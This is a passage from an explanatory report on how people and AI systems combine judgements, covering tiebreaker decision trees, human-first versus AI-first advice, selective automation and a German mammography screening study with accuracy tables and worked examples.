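3. If they differ, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and this second judgement is final.

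On a yes-or-no question, this amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the second person votes only to break a tie. At least one person always supports the final answer. The tree is neither AI-first nor human-first, because nobody receives advice.

### Results from ten datasets

In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), Berger and colleagues re-analysed ten datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI and worked out the decision the tree would have produced. They then compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

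| Task | How people got advice | Tree's lead (points) | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | AI-first | 6.6 | 49% |
| Criminal rearrest | Human-first | 5.8 | 38% |
| Skin cancer (20 dermatologists) | Human-first | 4.7 | 35% |
| Deepfake videos | Human-first | 4.6 | 42% |
| Skin cancer (109 dermatologists) | Human-first | 3.3 | 33% |
| News headlines | AI-first | 3.0 | 48% |
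| Colonoscopy, experts | Separate sessions | 2.2 | 20% |
| Book reviews | AI-first | 2.2 | 22% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | Separate sessions | 1.1 | 25% |
| Beer reviews | AI-first | 0.3 | 30% |

The tree was ahead in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.3). The interval included zero in four of them: the smaller skin cancer study, the headlines, the non-expert colonoscopies and the beer reviews. The average seems to count every case equally, and more than half the cases come from the rearrest study. Giving each dataset the same weight reduces the lead to about 3.4 points.

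### How tiebreakers differ from advised people

The first person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. People who received advice mostly kept their own answers, whether or not the AI was right.

| Disagreement | Share of all cases | Advised person ends up right | Tiebreaker is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

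Over 1,000 cases, the tree would gain about 78 right answers in the first row and lose about 43 in the second, a net gain of 35.

Tiebreakers never saw the AI's answer and had no earlier answer to defend, so they judged the case afresh rather than accepting or rejecting advice. If the AI is right, the tree gives the correct answer as long as at least one of the two people is right, but if the AI is wrong, both people must be right.

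The tree is therefore poor at catching the AI's mistakes. On cases where the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate than advised people and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. On cases where the AI was right, it was about 10 points more accurate than advised people. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. If those differences stayed the same, the tree would be more accurate overall than advised people whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. But an organisation that employs people mainly to catch the AI's errors would catch fewer if it used the tree.

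### The tree's accuracy in a worked example

If errors are independent and both people are right with probability *h*, then:

accuracy = P(both right) + P(human right, AI wrong) × *h* + P(human wrong, AI right) × *h*

This is the formula for a single advised person, with *h* in place of both *a* and 1 − *b*. If both people are right 75% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time, accuracy is 63.75 + 11.25 × 0.75 + 21.25 × 0.75, or 88.1%. The first person and the AI disagree in 32.5% of cases, which go to the second person. If the AI is right 65% of the time, accuracy is 80.6% and 42.5% of cases need a second person.

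In the earlier example, a single person working human-first reached 80.0% with the better AI and 75.3% with the weaker one. To match the tree's result with the better AI, a person who still rejected 80% of wrong advice would have to adopt 72% of right advice, instead of 34%.

Some of this lead comes from having another person. A vote without AI, in which a third person votes only to break a tie, would be right 84.4% of the time and need about 2.4 people per case. The tree is more accurate than this vote with the better AI, using about 1.3 people per case, and less accurate with the weaker one, using about 1.4. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), Berger and colleagues compared the tree with such a vote in six datasets. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. However, the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six.

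The tree also gives an organisation some control over which errors it makes. Most AI systems produce a probability, and the organisation chooses how high it must be to count as a "yes". If every AI output counts as a "yes", the final answer is "yes" whenever either person says "yes", which suits cancer screening. If no AI output does, the final answer is "yes" only when both people say "yes", which suits decisions where false alarms are especially harmful. Cutoffs in between give intermediate results.

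### Better judgement or more agreement with the AI?

Berger and colleagues conclude from the signal detection model described earlier that advised people did worse because their discrimination was too low and their response bias (reluctance to accept advice) was too high. In 37 of 41 comparisons, the model correctly predicted whether the tree or advised people would do better, using these two measures and the accuracy of the people and the AI.

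How much each problem mattered depended on the task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time, so they could have matched the tree just by following the AI more. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People's response bias was already close to neutral on that task, so they could have matched the tree only with much better discrimination.

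The same measures can be applied to the tiebreakers by treating agreement with the AI as acceptance of its advice. The pooled rates then give tiebreakers a discrimination of 0.48, almost the same as the 0.43 calculated earlier for advised people, so they were hardly better at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The main difference is that they agreed with the AI more often, in about 64% of disagreements compared with 29% for advised people. Their response bias is therefore −0.31, compared with 0.63 for advised people.

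This worked because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with the first person. Always siding with the AI would have correctly settled about 210 of the 340 disagreements per 1,000 cases, about as many as the tiebreakers did. A single person who followed a good AI more readily, whether because of training or because the AI's answer came first, might therefore gain much of the tree's advantage.

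### Comparison with explained advice

Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with 16 conditions in which people received explanations from the AI or information about its accuracy. These conditions covered another 50,390 decisions. The tree did better in 11 of them, about equally well in 2 and worse in 3.

This is weaker evidence than the count suggests. The tree had its largest leads in three of the 11, where people saw an explanation but not the AI's answer, so only the tree could use that answer. In seven of the other eight, the credible interval included zero. The exception was the larger skin cancer study, where the tree was about 3 points ahead and adding explanations to the AI's diagnosis did not make the dermatologists more accurate.

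All three conditions in which the tree did worse came from the hotel reviews. A tiebreaker who is right 51% of the time is little better than a coin toss, so most people would do better to accept the AI's answer. Telling people how accurate the AI was put them 6 points ahead of the tree.

### What the comparison leaves out

The advised workflow used one person per case and the tree used up to two, so a fairer comparison would also give the advised workflow a tiebreaker. Suppose one person judges the case before seeing the AI's answer, and any disagreement that remains afterwards goes to a second person who has seen neither answer. With the adoption rates of 34% and 20%, and a tiebreaker who is right 75% of the time, accuracy would be 88.2% with the better AI and 78.1% with the weaker one. The second person would be needed in 23% and 32% of cases, respectively.

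With the better AI, this is as accurate as the tree and needs fewer second opinions. So most of the tree's lead over a single person who judges before seeing the AI's answer seems to come from the second person, not from hiding the AI's answer from the first. With the weaker AI, hiding the answer raises accuracy by about 2.5 points, because the first person sometimes gives up a right answer after seeing it.

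Hiding the AI's answer from the tiebreaker is probably more important. *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts* (Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) models a panel whose members judge first, see the AI's answer, revise and then vote. Each member copies the AI with a fixed probability and otherwise keeps their first answer. If members' first answers to a yes-or-no question are right 75% of the time and the AI is wrong, the expected majority is also wrong once members copy the AI more than a third of the time. Adding members doesn't help then, because they copy the same mistake.

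The tree's performance also depends on how accurate the tiebreaker is. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without AI, Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by their unaided accuracy. With a tiebreaker from the top third, the tree beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on how good the first person was. With a tiebreaker from the bottom third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse. A clinic would therefore do better to have its best diagnosticians settle disagreements than to have them read every case first.

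Berger and colleagues simulated all these pairs from past data, so nobody in the datasets broke a tie. A real tiebreaker would know that a person and an AI had disagreed on every case, and might take more care or tire of seeing only hard cases. The first person might become careless, knowing that someone else would settle any disagreement. The advised people's results already include any carelessness the AI caused, while the tree's results were calculated as if everyone worked as they would without an AI.

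The re-analysis also doesn't test AI-first against human-first. In four of the datasets, people judged before seeing the advice. In the two colonoscopy datasets, doctors saw the same videos without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. In the other four, separate groups worked with and without AI, so Berger and colleagues had to infer adoption rates from the difference between the groups. The tree's average lead was 4.6 points on the human-first datasets and 3.0 on the four AI-first ones. The tasks, the AI systems and the people all differed, so this gap may not mean that AI-first advice works slightly better.

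The rearrest study tested both orders and found no clear difference in accuracy, although Berger and colleagues used only its human-first group. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the study in 2024 and found that judging first brought people's reliance on the AI closer to the ideal level but left them slightly worse at choosing which advice to follow. This fits the experiments in which the order changed how much people followed the AI more than how well they chose when to follow it.

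### When people and the AI make the same mistakes

The tree accepts any answer on which the first person and the AI agree, so a mistake they share never reaches the second person. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) gives an invented example of a hospital that checks 1,000 cases. The clinician alone is wrong in 8% of them, the AI alone in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71%. The hospital would therefore accept about 15 shared errors rather than the expected 7.

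Amoei and colleagues recommend measuring this overlap before adopting an AI and sending disagreements to an independent second clinician, as the tree does. But measuring it takes a lot of data. They suggest rejecting an AI if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. Even if the errors were independent, only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases would be precise enough to show that the AI met this standard, compared with 60% of audits with 20,000 cases.

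The tiebreaking rates suggest that human and AI errors often overlapped in the ten datasets. Tiebreakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong, so the cases the AI got wrong were evidently hard for people too. If the errors had been independent, the two rates would have been equal.

The table below repeats the worked example with these tiebreaking rates and enough overlap to be consistent with them. The share of cases in which only the person is right falls by 5 percentage points with the better AI and by 10 with the weaker one, and so does the share in which only the AI is right. The AI-first figures again use assumed adoption rates.

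| Accuracy | AI 85%, independent errors | AI 85%, overlapping errors | AI 65%, independent errors | AI 65%, overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Human-first | 80.0% | 79.3% | 75.3% | 73.9% |
| AI-first | 82.7% | 81.9% | 72.9% | 71.4% |
| Tree | 88.1% | 83.2% | 80.6% | 70.8% |

Overlap reduces the performance of the tree far more than that of a single advised person. With the better AI, the tree is still the best of the four but falls below the AI alone. With the weaker AI, it becomes the worst, even though it uses a second person. These figures are rough because the pooled rates come from datasets in which the AI was usually good, but they show that the 88.1% and 80.6% are optimistic.

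Berger and colleagues found in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that people's answers were more similar to each other's than to the AI's in five of the six datasets. This helps explain why replacing one of three human voters with an AI improved accuracy.

### What follows for one person who judges first

The tree requires a first judgement that the AI hasn't influenced, and a human-first workflow provides one. In the four human-first datasets, the tree did better than people who judged first and then decided whether to revise, so its results don't show that one person should do both. A recorded first answer is more useful when someone else settles any disagreement with the AI.

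If no second person is available, a rule can combine the two judgements. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested such a rule on 2,133 written medical cases, using 40,762 answers from physicians and the answers of five language models from 2024 or earlier. Physicians and models each gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The rule gave each diagnosis points for its position on each list, with more points if the source had been more accurate on earlier cases, and then added up the points.

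Adding one model to a single physician consistently improved accuracy. Adding a physician to a model helped too, although four of the five models were better than the average physician. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, a physician included it 30% to 38% of the time. Current models are much stronger, so adding a physician may now improve accuracy less.

Another rule gives more weight to whichever judge is more confident. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) tested it on the recognition of objects in noisy images and found that teams of people and machines did better than their best member. Teams made up only of machines did too, so a second AI that makes different mistakes might partly replace a tiebreaker. Unlike the tree, neither rule guarantees that a person chose the final answer.

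## When the cost of coordination cancels the gain

Combining a person with an AI takes time and can produce worse decisions than leaving the job to one of the two. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together, for a total of 370 comparisons.

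They used Hedges' g to put accuracy, errors and quality ratings on one scale. It divides the difference between two average scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean the combination did about 2.3 points worse. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| What the combination is compared with | Hedges' g |
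|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 |
| The better of people and AI, all experiments | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when that was the AI | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, when that was the people | 0.46 |
| The better of the two, decisions | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, creating content | 0.19 (not significant) |

People usually did better with AI help than alone, but on average the combination did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Only 34 comparisons involved creating content, such as writing or images, but their results differed significantly from those for decisions.

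In their preprint *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues compared the type of task, the kind of AI, explanations and the participants' expertise, among other features, but not whether the AI's advice came before or after people's own judgement. In over 95% of the combinations, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which happens in both AI-first and human-first workflows.

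The preprint also reports signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the 0.64 may be too high. The AI systems are also all old. Measured against the better of the human or the AI alone, g rose from −0.56 in experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 (not significantly different from zero) in those published in 2023. That improvement may not have continued, because AI has since overtaken people at many tasks, and combinations did worst where the AI was better alone.

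Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is less accurate than the AI alone. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which is more accurate than either alone.

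If the errors were independent, people could have reached 69% on the hotel task without any skill at choosing advice, by following the AI in a random 78% of disagreements. To reach 90% on the birds, people must have accepted at least 65% of the AI's corrections and rejected at least 78% of its wrong advice on birds they could classify alone. These two results therefore support the explanation. But a combination can also beat a weak AI and lose to a strong one without any change in how well people judge advice. In the earlier worked example, human-first accuracy was 80.0% with an AI that was right 85% of the time, which is worse than that AI alone. With the same adoption rates and an AI that was right 65% of the time, it was 75.3%, slightly better than the person or the AI alone.

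### Whether people had a chance to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these experiments underestimate what people and AI can do together. They re-examined all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any condition.

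With feedback, a person and an AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without feedback they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). The evidence for a difference between the two conditions was weak overall but stronger where the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31. With both, g was 0.30, but this estimate came from only 24 comparisons and its credible interval included zero.

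None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. A draft from May 2026, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, made a stronger claim in its title than the version published that September. The published version adds that causal conclusions need new experiments. Feedback doesn't always help, since it lowered the scores of Green and Chen's AI-first participants.

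If feedback does help, it might help more in a human-first workflow. People who record their own answer before seeing the AI's can later compare how often each was right, but people who saw the AI's answer first can't easily separate their own accuracy from the AI's.

### Automating the cases where the AI is confident

An organisation can also divide the cases between person and AI, so that they rarely have to combine their judgements. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI classified an image when its confidence was higher than the confidence it predicted for a person, and passed the rest to people. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, by Lai and colleagues, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared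 with 5.8 for summaries people wrote without AI.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, last revised in August 2026, developed a method for deciding which cases to automate. It requires an AI whose probabilities are calibrated, so that 90% of the statements it rates as 90% likely to be true are true. If people who see that rating are right less than 90% of the time, they would do better to follow the AI, so it should decide these cases alone. At a rating of 50%, following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, so a person who does better than that should decide.

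In July 2024, 1,501 Americans recruited online took part in an experiment to find where people do better. Each person judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false, with GPT-4o's probability on the screen. Participants could search the web, which GPT-4o could not, and they earned more for accurate answers.

People underused the AI's predictions. When the AI gave a statement less than a 33% or more than a 69% chance of being true, they would have done better to follow it every time. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. People were right 62% of the time on statements the AI rated at 50%.

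In September 2024, new participants tried several arrangements. The times below are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

| Who decided | Accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% | 48 |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 |
| AI | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% | 16 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with the AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 |

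Selective automation, in which the AI alone decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest, was more accurate than having people decide every case with AI help, and it took less than half the human time. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. The order can also make little difference here, because the AI has already decided the cases where its answer would be most informative. On the others, its probability is too close to 50% to help much, whether people see it before or after making their own judgement.

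Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a statistical rule combining people's ratings with the AI's probabilities could reach 75.3% accuracy, barely above selective automation. Asking people first would therefore probably add almost nothing. This evidence is indirect, because the study did not test a human-first workflow and the ratings came from people who had already seen the AI's probability. Independent ratings might contain more information.

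In their analysis, people underused the AI mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found themselves. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their doubts about the AI would have added only 0.1. Showing people how often they are wrong might therefore improve accuracy more than telling them that the AI is good.

The 2026 version estimates accuracy with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements, and 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels. If people decided every statement with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. With selective automation, people would decide 14% of the statements and accuracy would be 86.7%.

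People spent about 44 seconds on each statement passed to them, so each of those last few right answers would take about half an hour of human time, compared with about 20 minutes with GPT-4o. As the AI improves, people need more time to find each error they correct.

A serious drawback of selective automation is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. GPT-4o would have made roughly 90 of these per 1,000 statements. The method also depends on the AI's probabilities staying calibrated, and an unfamiliar kind of case could make an AI confident and wrong.

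### Counting the same evidence twice

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, the benefit of AI help equals the value of the new information it provides minus the loss from using that information badly, so help does harm when the loss is larger. The same research group at MIT developed this idea into a model that can be fitted to data. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) focus on correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence even though it partly rests on things they already know.

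The model breaks the evidence in a case into separate cues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap adds up the evidence like this:

total evidence = own evidence + β × AI's evidence

Evidence here is measured in log-odds, so adding evidence is equivalent to multiplying odds. The person adds the AI's evidence, weighted by their trust β, to their own and answers "yes" if the total is positive. At β = 1, the AI's evidence gets full weight. The sum is correct only if the person and the AI share no cues, because any shared cue counts twice.

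Suppose a person is right 75% of the time and an AI 65%, and the AI has no cue that the person lacks. An ideal reasoner would ignore the AI and stay at 75%. Under the model's equations, someone who adds the AI's evidence at full weight would be right about 73.8% of the time. That is the worst result possible for this person at full weight, so double-counting by itself lowers accuracy only slightly. The loss is larger if the person trusts the AI too much. Double-counting also makes people too confident in answers they don't change.

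A weak AI can make a person less accurate only when λ, the share of the AI's cues that the person already has, is greater than 1 − β/2, where β is the weight the person gives the AI's advice. This threshold is one-half at full weight and three-quarters at half weight, so some distrust protects people who double-count shared cues. But distrust also wastes good advice, and with any overlap, a sufficiently accurate AI does better alone than with a person who double-counts.

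In the model, the pair can do worse than the person when the AI is weak, or worse than the AI when the AI is strong, but never worse than both. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, the press release about this research, contradicts this by stating that heavy overlap can make the pair worse than either would be alone.

Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. In this human-first workflow, people recorded an answer and their confidence, saw a response from one of two language models from 2024, and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 people.

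| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Person with AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Overlap (λ) | 0.07 | 0.13 |

People working alone were right 61% of the time, so both models helped them a lot. But people who worked with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, mainly because they trusted it too little. They gave its evidence only about 29% of the weight it deserved. They followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements, while a simulated rule that used their confidence and GPT-4o's accuracy on each question followed it in 92%. The rule raised accuracy to 87.7%, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. With the weaker model, the same rule did worse than the people, who could read the model's reasoning and judge whether it made sense.

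The experiment is therefore a weak test of the harm from double-counting. The data ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely, but weren't enough to determine how aware of it they were. At their level of trust, the model predicts harm only if the overlap exceeds 0.86, far above either measured value.

Double-counting may matter more when a person and an AI examine the same image. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring discusses an experiment with hundreds of radiologists, apparently the one described earlier in which AI help brought no average improvement. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also failed to allow for the evidence they shared with it. This double-counting made them perform worse when the AI was uncertain. Moehring suggests that a slightly less accurate AI, trained on information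 people don't have, could sometimes help them more.

The model doesn't include the order of judgement. Still, a human-first workflow could increase the overlap if the person types their answer into a chatbot before it analyses the case, as doctors did in Everett and colleagues' study.

### What each order costs

Both workflows use up human time, but on different things.

| Cost | AI-first | Human-first |
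|---|---|---|
| Checking false marks | All of them | Only those that differ from the person's own marks |
| Examining the case | People can shorten their search | People examine every case in full |
| Reopening finished judgements | Rarely | Whenever the AI disagrees |
| Tiebreakers | No recorded disagreement to trigger one | Another reading for each disagreement sent on |
| Delay | Person waits for the AI before starting | Case waits for a second look |
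| Unaided skill | People practise it less | People practise it on every case |

The earlier worked example gives an idea of how much time reconsidering takes. With the AI that is right 85% of the time, a person who judges first and then reconsiders raises their accuracy from 75% to 80%. Over 1,000 cases, they disagree with the AI 325 times and get 50 more answers right by reconsidering. If each disagreement takes half a minute to reconsider, the total is about 163 minutes, or 3.3 minutes for each extra correct decision.

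That is a small amount of time to spend if a mistake means a missed cancer. But with an AI that is right only 65% of the time, 425 disagreements produce a net gain of about 3 correct decisions, at more than an hour each. Each disagreement takes the same time in both cases, but the second produces almost no gain.

Even with the better AI, the calculation leaves out the person's first judgement, which takes the most time. If each judgement takes three minutes, 1,000 cases take 50 hours. The AI alone would get 850 cases right without those hours, compared with 800 for the person with its help. Sending the remaining disagreements to a second person could raise accuracy above 85%, but would take more time.

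An AI-first workflow can reduce the time per case, but it makes careful checking harder to sustain. Cachon, a professor of operations quoted by Wharton Human AI Research, points out that as an AI improves, workers have less reason to inspect its output, so employers must pay more to motivate them. If a proper check takes three minutes, a checker meets a mistake every 20 minutes when the AI is wrong in 15% of cases, but only every five hours when it is wrong in 1%. Recording their own judgement first gives people something to do besides looking for rare mistakes, though they can record it carelessly too.

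Loss of unaided skill is the hardest drawback to measure. Most of the experiments covered so far were much too short to detect it. Wharton Human AI Research reports a suggestion to remove AI occasionally to keep people in practice, but gives no evidence on how often this would be necessary.

In the worked example with the better AI, the assumed accuracy was 82.7% for AI-first and 80.0% for human-first. That advantage would disappear if working AI-first gradually lowered people's unaided accuracy from 75% to 69% while working human-first preserved it. A smaller decline would still do harm whenever the AI was unavailable or wrong, because people would then have to rely on their own skill.

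### Why organisations might keep people involved

Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, so some decisions need a person regardless of average accuracy. The relevant comparison is then with the person alone, and people usually do better with AI help than without it, as they did in the fact-checking experiment. Either order can leave a named person responsible for the answer, but only human-first records what that person thought before seeing the AI's suggestion.

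Average accuracy also treats all mistakes as equal. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions, rare errors can be extremely harmful, and it may be worth including people who prevent them even if the AI is better on average. In the worked example, the AI alone makes 150 mistakes in 1,000 cases. The person who judges first prevents 90 of these but adds 140 others by rejecting correct advice. Before counting their time, keeping the person is worthwhile if the mistakes they prevent are on average at least 1.6 times as harmful as the ones they add.

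Conditions can also change after an organisation has tested its AI. If a new scanner reduced the AI's accuracy from 85% to 65%, human-first accuracy would fall only from 80.0% to 75.3%. Human-first would do better overall than the AI alone if the new scanner were in use more than about a third of the time.

Most organisations would stop using a failing AI sooner than that if they noticed the failure. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports Vaccaro's view that many organisations overestimate the systems they already have, and recommends randomised tests of people, AI and the two together. Between such tests, independent first judgements can provide a warning. In the example, the drop in the AI's accuracy would raise the rate of disagreement between people and the AI from 32.5% to 42.5%, which would probably be noticeable within about 200 cases. An organisation could get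 this warning by having people judge only a random sample of cases before they see the AI's answer.

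## What deployed systems show

Experiments with older computer-aided detection in mammography found benefits that did not appear in practice. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (2023) reports that in routine screening, the software led to more recalls, more biopsies and longer reading times without finding more cancers. Evidence from routine use is therefore valuable, but it rarely compares the two orders, because hospitals usually adopt a system that works in only one. Their records can allow a comparison with no AI, but not with the other order.

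### A second look in German breast screening

The PRAIM study tested a form of prompted reconsideration in breast screening at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compares two groups of women from the study. For 260,739 women, at least one radiologist used AI software to read the mammograms. For the other 201,079, neither radiologist did.

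In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

The software has a feature called the safety net. The radiologist first reads the mammograms without any marks from the AI. If the radiologist sees nothing suspicious but the AI has rated the examination as highly suspicious, the software shows an alert and marks the suspicious region. The radiologist then accepts or rejects the suggestion.

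| Safety net, AI group | Examinations | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 | 15.2 |
| Radiologist saw nothing suspicious and got a prompt | 2,233 | 8.6 |
| Radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 | 4.1 |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 2.1 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 0.8 |

The German radiologists accepted 48% of the prompts, while the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment changed their answers in only about 5% of disagreements with the AI. The German prompts were rare, appeared at the moment of decision and showed where to look. Accepting one also committed the radiologist to little, because it only sent the case to a consensus conference.

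About one prompt in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. In the earlier example of rare targets, about one mark in 100 was useful, and people might learn to dismiss all the marks. The safety net reduces this risk by using a high threshold, but it gives no prompt for cancers that the AI scores as less suspicious.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected prompts were right, so the study can't show how well radiologists chose which prompts to accept. If all the rejected prompts were wrong, radiologists accepted every correct prompt (*a* = 100%) and 43% of the wrong ones (*b*). If 100 of the rejected prompts were right, *a* would be 67% and *b* 45%. Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate this with two to three years of follow-up.

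The table below compares the two groups before and after a statistical adjustment for differences between them.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and the recall rates did not differ significantly. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, so finding more of them could lead to unnecessary treatment.

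### How much the prompts can explain

The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination. The software also labels clearly unsuspicious examinations as "normal", and radiologists could see this label in their worklist before choosing. Some read the "normal" examinations with the AI software and then switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because it had better zoom functions. As a result, cancer was more common among the examinations read without AI.

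Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave more weight to examinations that, judging by which radiologists read them and whether the AI had labelled them "normal", were about equally likely to be read with or without AI.

The adjustment reversed the difference in recalls. The labels can't explain this, because the AI group had more "normal" examinations and should have had fewer recalls for that reason alone. The radiologists who used the AI most often probably recalled more women even without it. The recall result therefore depends heavily on the adjustment, but radiologists found more cancers in the AI group with or without the adjustment.

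To check for remaining bias, Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. The average difference was 0.8%, close to zero as expected if the method works, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could still be present.

The 204 cancers diagnosed after radiologists accepted prompts amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, most of the adjusted difference of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which may overstate the safety net's benefit. The other radiologist might have flagged some of them without a prompt. Radiologists who knew that a safety net would follow may also have searched less carefully the first time, and so needed prompts for cancers they would normally have found.

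Random assignment would remove much of this doubt. Eisemann and colleagues cite MASAI, a randomised trial from 2023 in which AI sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two. Screening with AI found 20% more cancers (confidence interval 0% to 50%), while recalls rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. The trial compared screening with and without AI, not the two orders. Screening finds cancer in only about six women in 1,000, so a trial comparing the orders would need roughly 270,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative difference in detection rates.

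### "Normal" labels before the reading

The "normal" labels in the same system are AI-first, because radiologists see them before they open the mammograms. The AI labelled 59% of examinations in the AI group "normal". Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the others.

The safety net can only add recalls, and it added up to 2.1 per 1,000 women. If AI use left the recall rate unchanged or lowered it, something else must have prevented a similar number of recalls. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that radiologists were less likely to recall a woman if the AI had labelled her examination "normal". The unadjusted figures don't clearly support this, since radiologists recalled 12.3 per 1,000 women with a "normal" label in the AI group and 10.8 in the other group. But radiologists recalled more women overall in the AI group, so these figures can't rule out an effect.

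The labels may also have led radiologists to miss cancers. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations labelled "normal", or 0.13 per 1,000. The AI also labelled the other group's examinations, but radiologists did not see those labels while reading. They found 25 cancers among the 107,164 labelled "normal", or 0.23 per 1,000. If the labels caused the whole difference, radiologists in the AI group missed about 16 cancers because of them, far fewer than the safety net may have helped them find. The cancer counts are small, and radiologists' choice of software could also explain the difference, but the pattern resembles the missed targets in the pre-marking experiments.

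Radiologists also get a hint from the AI when an examination has no "normal" label. In the AI group, they found cancer in 15.7 per 1,000 of these examinations, more than twice the overall rate. Because they can see that the label is missing before the first reading, even the judgements that trigger the safety net aren't fully independent of the AI.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the results if nobody had read the examinations labelled "normal". The adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and radiologists would have read 57% fewer examinations. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the examinations that the AI did not label "normal", where radiologists read the images before seeing any marks. Reading all the "normal" examinations in the AI group once, at 39 seconds each, takes about 1,680 hours, or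 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers found among them.

### Checks on finished chest X-ray reports

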